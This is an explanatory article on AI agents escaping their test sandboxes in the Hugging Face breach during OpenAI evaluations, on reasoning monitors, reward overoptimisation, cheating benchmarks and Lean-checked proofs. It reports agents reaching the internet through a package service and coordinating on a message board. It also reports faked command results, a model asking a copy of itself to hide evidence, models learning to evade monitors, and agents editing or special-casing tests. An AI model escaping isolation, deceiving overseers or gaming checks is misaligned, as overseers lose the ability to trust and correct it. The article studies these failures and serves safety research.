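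Isolation failed because the agents, which had no direct internet access, could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents also used it to find one another. After earlier misuse caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. AISI's systems had withstood a similar attempt by a single agent, but OpenAI's had to withstand tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, where one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

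### Monitors, alerts and human decisions

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a new kind of misconduct would be a fairer test.

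According to OpenAI's technical report, other warnings did reach people. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The people who led the response to the July outage didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI didn't detect the activity that led it to discover the break-in until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

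The volume of text also made human review difficult. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 6% of them, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would almost certainly have included at least one of theirs. Even with 60,000 agents, the chance would have been about 64%. But a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments, so nobody could have read 50 in full. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did.

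A transcript is also useful only if it is accurate. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained command results that agents had faked. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are different from the transcripts the investigators received. An evaluator that relies on transcripts would need to keep them where the agent cannot reach them.

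### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They examined far more material than METR usually sees, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which were similar to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. However, OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run the research model that had led the attack.

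The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading to AI. GPT-5.6 Sol agents searched the transcripts and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The agents made a number of errors that took time to find, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge they could not rule out deliberate deception in its analysis. The broad account is still well supported because the messages themselves and OpenAI's separate investigation also back it up. The percentages for motives and attitudes are much less certain.

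### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down whole groups of evaluations at once.

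OpenAI is putting separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider computer cluster, so that one compromised service should no longer open a route to the internet. It is also expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and give credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This credit also matters for measurement, because if an honest "I can't solve this" always scores zero on a benchmark, a model can only gain by continuing to try, even when the task is impossible.

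Evaluators could also plant a few tasks they know are impossible. Any success on one would prove a flaw or a shortcut, without anyone having to interpret the model's reasoning. This would work only while agents could not tell which tasks were planted. Evaluators would also have to secure the isolation first, because impossible tasks led the agents towards the message board.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR argues that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst future cases, and should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

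## Training AI models against the check itself

A developer with a monitor that catches cheating can train the model against it by cutting the model's reward whenever the monitor raises a flag. The model is then rewarded for avoiding flags, whether or not it stops cheating. Researchers measured the effects of training against a simpler kind of check years before agents began breaking out of their tests.

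### Optimising a learned score

Developers often train chatbots to score well with a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Finding out when this stops improving the answers would require a constant supply of new human ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers used the gold model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and tracked its score from the gold model.

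They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. KL divergence measures how far either method moves the chatbot from its starting point. It is zero if the behaviour hasn't changed, and it grows as the chatbot gives answers that the original would rarely have given. If its answers are typically 55 times as likely as they were at the start, the divergence is about 4, the natural logarithm of 55. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these formulas fitted well:

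best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate. Both depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

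| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 148 takes about 400 times as much computing and gives a result a third worse, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

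In reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

Gold reward peaks later with a better reward model. Larger reward models had a lower β, and in the best-of-n formula, halving β while α stays the same doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold reward there. Training the reward model on more of the gold model's comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, had only the same effect as stopping early.

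Another option is to collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model during training. By the researchers' calculation, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward, so four rounds would add only twice as much as two. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also applied to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, showed the same rise and fall. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

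*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reviews work showing that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence gives only an upper limit. For example, if a chatbot can give just two answers and starts out equally likely to give either, always choosing the same one produces a divergence of 0.69, however many samples the developer draws. Depending on the reward model's errors, quality can also improve throughout, get worse from the start, or fall and then recover, instead of rising and then falling. A reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

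The damage can also occur without training. In one of Wahi's cases, an automatic search rewrote the instructions for a model that looked for defects. The model's pass rate with an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions used vocabulary the judge favoured, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

The effect of the amount of preference data is still poorly understood. The 2022 experiments found no simple formula for it, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is still working towards one. The gold model also left out the possibility that people may prefer an answer that only looks right, which is a problem for Arena too.

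### Keeping a monitor out of training

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for misbehaviour that a monitor detects can teach the model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Developers therefore face a choice between using a monitor to improve a model and using it to find out how the model behaves.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a monitor catches 80 of them. The developer then trains the model against the monitor until it catches none. The model may have stopped only the cheating that the monitor could detect, which would leave 20 cases, or it may have learned to disguise its cheating, which could leave all 100. The monitor catches none in either case, so the developer can no longer use it to judge whether the training worked.

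A second monitor that wasn't used in training could distinguish the two cases, provided it misses different things from the first. If both monitors read only the model's written reasoning, a model that learns to leave its plans out of that reasoning will evade both. The second monitor also becomes somewhat less useful if the developer keeps retraining until it stops flagging problems, because that optimises the model against it too. But choosing the best of a few training runs optimises against the monitor much less strongly than thousands of automatic updates do.

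OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on models' written reasoning, so that monitors could keep using it. METR counted OpenAI's restraint on this point among the reassuring signs in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Instead of applying such pressure, a developer that finds cheating can fix the task so that the shortcut no longer earns a reward. This removes the incentive to cheat without teaching the model what the monitor looks for, but someone has to understand each shortcut first.

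Models can also learn to game honesty checks used in training. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to fill their answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The agents had also started addressing reviewers their instructions never mentioned.

### When learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also start misbehaving elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks where those methods worked. When the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it also behaved worse on all six of their tests for other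 misconduct. It faked agreement with its training, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. For comparison, the researchers also trained on the same tasks while discouraging cheating.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations improved the model's behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that checked only chats would have concluded that the problem was solved.

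Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the habit no longer spread to other kinds of misconduct, presumably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to break rules. Inoculation could limit the harm from shortcuts that the developer has missed, but it doesn't make scores on tasks with those shortcuts more accurate. The study doesn't show how soon an ordinary model would discover the shortcuts, because the researchers had taught them to the model in advance.

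### Tests that honest work cannot pass

Evaluators could plant impossible tasks to catch shortcuts, and they can also use them to measure how often a model cheats. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built ImpossibleBench from such tasks by giving programming problems deliberately faulty tests. If a problem asks for a function that adds two numbers, for instance, one test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, so an agent can pass only by editing the tests or writing a special case for those inputs, and any pass counts as cheating.

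In practice, a few passes need a closer look. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used these problems and counted a pass as honest if it came from a general formula that happened to fit the faulty test. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were cheating, but the figure rose to at least 99% after Vaid revised the detector.

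Phan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an agent that notices an obvious contradiction may conclude that the test is broken and repair it openly, which is what many users would want. Vaid's instructions dealt with this by forbidding agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and by telling them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. But the benchmark then measures whether agents obey an explicit ban, which users rarely write.

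### CheatBench and Gray Swan's benchmark

CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in September 2026, leaves most of the rules implicit. Its tasks range from mathematical research to drawing. In one, an agent competes to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file contains a pointer to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

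The overall rate is an average over ten categories. Nine of them track attempts to cheat, and the tenth measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards a user's opinion. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) released its own benchmark on 1 December as part of a public tracker. The table combines results from that benchmark and CheatBench for models that appear in both.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
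|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 9.5% at most |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Gray Swan's announcement gives only a range for the best models, including GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the last two figures come from the news site Fakti. On CheatBench, GPT-6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also had rates of 70% or more.

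Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Gemini or Grok on both benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate is at least five times as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's benchmark. Wording could explain a difference that large. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, Astra's rate fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, while Gemini's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. If Gray Swan's 25 scenarios make the rules clearer than CheatBench does, Astra would cheat much less on them, without a similar improvement from Gemini.

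CheatBench's rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Opus 5.5's rate was zero in five categories but 62% in mathematical research, which accounts for more than half of its overall score.

Some of CheatBench's tasks look possible but can't be passed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces, and the grader for creative writing gives a good mark only to text that nearly matches another candidate's. These tasks show what agents do after repeated failure, so the cheating rates don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday work. The definition of cheating is also sometimes strict. In the jigsaw task, for example, it includes using code to crop the picture.

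Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent that cheats 4.1% of the time has a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20 independent opportunities. At 0.8%, the rate TechRadar reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is about 15%.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. Like Arena, it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories.

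### Whether cheating has fallen

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found cheating rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models in May. CheatBench found higher rates in September, but the different tasks could explain the entire increase. Comparing successive models on the same tasks gives better evidence of whether cheating has changed. Across the nine CheatBench categories that record cheating attempts, the average rate fell from 48.8% for Claude Opus 5 to about 11% for Opus 5.5, but only from 86.4% for Grok 4.6 to about 85% for Grok 4.7.

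Cheating seems to be increasing over the longer term. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models from the same developers. They found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to use the ones they found. Even so, GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the photograph tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from a research institute that has long warned about AI risks, concludes that modern agents often cheat, sometimes while referring to the instructions that forbid it.

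OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. It attributes the improvement to better training. But a monitor produced those flags, so their number would also have fallen if Astra had become better at avoiding detection. METR had warned of this after testing Sol, citing incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training may be accidentally teaching models to evade monitors.

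Tests that a model can pass only by cheating, such as ImpossibleBench, would help to show whether fewer alarms mean less cheating or better hiding. If a new model sets off half as many alarms but passes just as many impossible tests, it has probably become better at hiding its cheating. A fall in both would be evidence of real improvement, unless the model has learned to recognise the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that such recognition limits what its own alignment tests can show.

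In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the attempts where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This may mean that suspicion doesn't make agents behave better, but agents that never found the planted clue could skew the comparison, since they had little reason to suspect a trap and no chance to use the clue.

For example, suppose 50 of 100 agents never find the clue, and none of those cheat. Of the other 50, 20 suspect a trap and 14 of them cheat (70%), while 30 suspect nothing and 27 of them cheat (90%). Among agents who find the clue, then, suspicion makes them less likely to cheat. Yet across all 100, the cheating rate is 70% among those who suspect a trap and only 34% among the 80 who don't. As with Sol, agents may also recognise a test without saying so.

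A better experiment would give a model the same opportunity to cheat in settings that differ in how much they look like a test, such as a copy of a real work session and an obvious exam. If the model cheats more in the work session, its good behaviour in the exam depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Evaluators would also need to know which monitors the developer had used in training. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

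### How cheating spreads between agents

A check can also influence agents without training, if they can see its verdicts on one another's work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a message board, and many workplace agents share files. Vaid tested the effect of such sharing in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems under instructions that forbade cheating.

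Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file listing their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the file was empty. Vaid traced most of this to agents being told, in one sentence, that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not told this.

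Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat (34%) still cheated. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

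There are two likely reasons for this. Accepting a cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and rejecting it removes that suggestion. But even a rejected cheat in the file shows agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. None of the 17 experiments tested this.

Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the tests had already accepted it. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

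Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively.

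Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That fits its low cheating rates on the other two benchmarks, though with only 84 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 4%. An earlier study that Vaid cites found the reverse among older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

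All the experiments used programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often cheating would start in a working team. Vaid recommends that teams of agents label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In these experiments, that rule would have kept the first cheat from being accepted just for passing the faulty visible test, but agents could still have copied the method from a teammate's rejected code.

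## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A faulty software test can accept a wrong program because it checks only some of the program's results. A computer can check a mathematical proof much more strictly by going through every step, since each has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read, but other mathematicians and programmers confirmed within a day that it was correct.

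### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs, and most files build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Here are three short examples:

```lean
theorem small_sum : 1 + 1 = 2 := by decide
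theorem wrong_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 := by decide
def BigClaim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

In the first two lines, the statement comes after the colon and the proof after `:=`. The command `decide` tries to prove the statement by calculation. It succeeds on the first line and fails on the second, so Lean reports an error there. Lean accepts the third line, which names a false statement without offering a proof of it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns against confusing a named statement with a proved one.

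A small program called the kernel checks every finished proof, whether it came from a mathematician, a command like `decide` or an AI model that often makes mistakes. *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's (2026) notes from an MIT course, describes the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is tied to the distribution of prime numbers. For a number s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

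Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they had checked that the problem's formal statement was right, the code compiled, the theorem proved was the expected one, and the proof was valid. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof with no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere.

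Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of further checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also repeated the checks and found no errors.

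On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again written with Claude. One was written to be readable and has about 300,000 lines, while the other was written to be short and has about 76,000. Rubinstein had finished checking the shorter one by the next day, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rewrite made the check much easier for other people to repeat, though it didn't make the theorem any more certain in principle, because the kernel checks long and short proofs equally strictly.

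Confidence in a result like this depends on four separate questions.

| Question | How a supposed proof could fail | Evidence for this proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It defines the zeta function wrongly | It uses Mathlib's existing statement |
| Does the proof use extra assumptions? | It assumes the hypothesis itself | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
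| Is the kernel sound? | A bug lets a false step through | Two checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof |
| Do independent checkers agree? | One program has a bug that the others lack | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accept it |

### Whether the statement is right

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement as part of a larger project on these functions, and Mathlib's maintainers had also checked it. Alpöge and Claude therefore worked towards a target set by other people, who had no reason to make it easy.

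Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This serves as a check because some of those statements are about counting primes and don't mention the zeta function. A mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function would probably have prevented anyone from deriving them.

Formal statements can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a puzzle asks for two different whole numbers whose difference is zero. There are none, but Lean accepts this solution:

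```lean
example : ∃ a b : Nat, a ≠ b ∧ a - b = 0 := ⟨3, 5, by decide⟩
```

Lean's `Nat` type contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on but no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The proof is valid, but the statement should have used a type that includes negative numbers. An AI system rewarded for any proof the kernel accepts would earn full marks for this one.

One public claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis had a similar problem. In posts kept in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean users' forum, its author admitted after objections that they had not understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. The rebuilt version proved the hypothesis "as a biconditional", meaning that it was true if and only if some other statement was. This leaves the hypothesis open until someone proves the other statement. A reader can see this from the theorem statement without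 reading the proof.

Trying to prove a statement can also reveal a mistake in it, but only if the mistake makes the statement false. A mathematician quoted by skybrian-links asked two AI models to write an account of some theory needed for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A company's formalisation tool then found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims in the account. If the mistake had instead made the claim too easy to prove, the tool could have proved it without anyone noticing the mistake.

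Some famous problems don't yet have a usable formal statement. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal versions of seven prize problems, marks its statement of the Hodge conjecture as incomplete and not a valid target.

### Extra assumptions

Lean lets users declare new axioms, including false ones, and mark gaps in a proof with the word `sorry`. Anyone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Unfinished work can also reach the public, as when González (2025) shared a Lean project on the hypothesis that included extra files with incomplete code, and later posted a new version. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems, and the list also shows any gaps. For all five main theorems in Alpöge's files, the list contained only the three standard axioms.

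On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof to a wider class of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles and declares three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the mathematical literature. This is a reasonable way to avoid formalising everything at once, but someone has to confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem exactly. An axiom that is slightly too strong could make the whole extension worthless, even if every later step is valid.

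### Bugs in the kernel

Lean's kernel has had bugs, and AI has helped people find them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, though such a program already had simpler ways to do that.

A more serious case followed the same month. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. From 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which was produced with AI assistance, had no declared gaps and exploited a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from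 which any statement would follow. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that an independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Nanoda's bug was different, but The Lean Language Reference explains that one proof could exploit both. Agreement between checkers is very good evidence against accidental errors, because separately written programs are unlikely to fail on the same step by chance. It is weaker evidence when a person or AI system may have searched for a proof that fools both.

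The bug was in the kernel's handling of a feature called nested inductive types. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, had already warned that this feature was one reason an older proof that Lean's logic is sound no longer applied directly. It recommended testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification of the checker itself.

The Riemann proof benefited from all three. Two of the programs that accepted it, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees rest on further mathematical assumptions, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, but they rule out a bug like the one in July. The content of the files is also evidence against an exploit, because someone who can prove a contradiction can prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few more lines and doesn't need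 17 million lines of number theory.

### Why optimisation mostly produces real proofs

If the statement is right and the checker is sound, an accepted proof is what the evaluator wanted. A developer can train a model against the kernel indefinitely, and each new success is still a proof. The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on chance, so choosing the one success from many attempts doesn't inflate it. A confident tone or tidy layout doesn't affect the verdict either. Very long proofs can strain the software. Five of the 175,187 files in the Riemann proof hit a calculation limit in one checker, but they passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

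Optimisation can still exploit flaws in the software around the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones for this reason, and recommends the tool Comparator for high-risk cases. The evaluator writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, exports it, and checks it with the kernel outside the isolated environment. It also confirms that the submission proves the evaluator's statement, so a submission can't pass by changing the definition of addition. Comparator didn't stop the July exploit, because the bug was in the kernel itself.

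The evaluator's statement of the problem is then the most likely source of error. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a Computational Complexity blog post about another AI proof, also judged a wrongly coded problem more likely than a bug in Lean. When the real problems are very hard, even a small share of wrong statements can account for most of the apparent successes. Suppose someone formalises 1,000 open problems, and 20 of the statements contain a slip that makes them easy. If an AI system solves those 20 and 5 of the real problems, 80% of its apparent breakthroughs are mistakes, although only 2% of the statements were wrong. To find this out, an expert would have to read the 25 solved statements but not the proofs.

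### A counterexample that is quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, needed much less machinery to settle. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it.

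In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable model found a map that breaks the rule. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* says that the model worked alone and that Alpöge announced the result in a tweet. You can check such a map with ordinary algebra by calculating the determinant and then confirming that two different points go to the same place, which means the map can't be reversed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that other people had verified the result by the next morning.

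The Jacobian conjecture is a claim about all maps of a certain kind, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. A mathematician can inspect the whole counterexample and needs to trust little more than a computer algebra program to check it. The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros, so proving it took a general argument, however many zeros had been found in the right place. Nobody could read that argument, but Lean made it possible to check. Neither check measures how hard the result was to find.

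### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes the theorem, but it is much weaker evidence of the skill of whoever produced it. Alpöge says he directed the research for about six weeks and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He may well be right, but the kernel would have accepted the same files if either of them had done everything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge has also acknowledged he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. A committee that treated the theorem as a credential, as medical programmes treat publications, would learn little about what mathematics its author could do without the model.

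A proof can also be a translation of something already known. Anthropic had earlier used AI to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says that the new part is the verification. Translating a long published argument into Lean takes considerable skill, but a different skill from discovering the argument. Retrieval can't explain the Riemann proof, because there was no known proof to retrieve.

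A proof also doesn't show how often the solver fails. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude failed in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, though it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving some theorem each time it tries, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 5,000 independent attempts. The theorem is then just as certain as if the first attempt had worked, but a user who gives the model one try at a similar problem will almost certainly not get a valid proof.

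To measure skill, an evaluator needs a set of problems chosen in advance, a record of every attempt and some confidence that the answers weren't in the training data. An AI formalisation leaderboard run by Lean meets these requirements only in part. It accepts any solution that passes Comparator, but its organisers prefer problems that already have a public solution in ordinary mathematical language. It therefore mainly tests whether a model can turn known mathematics into valid Lean, and the organisers say it doesn't measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

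### Other work with complete specifications

A similar check is possible wherever people can write down everything that makes an answer correct. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. A sorting program also has a short specification, but it is easy to leave half of it out. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

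Translation between formal languages works well because the original text supplies the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on program verification into Lean, and software generated the condition that each translation had to meet. The models produced verified translations of 97% of the statements on their own. People solved six of the hardest, and the models then completed the rest.

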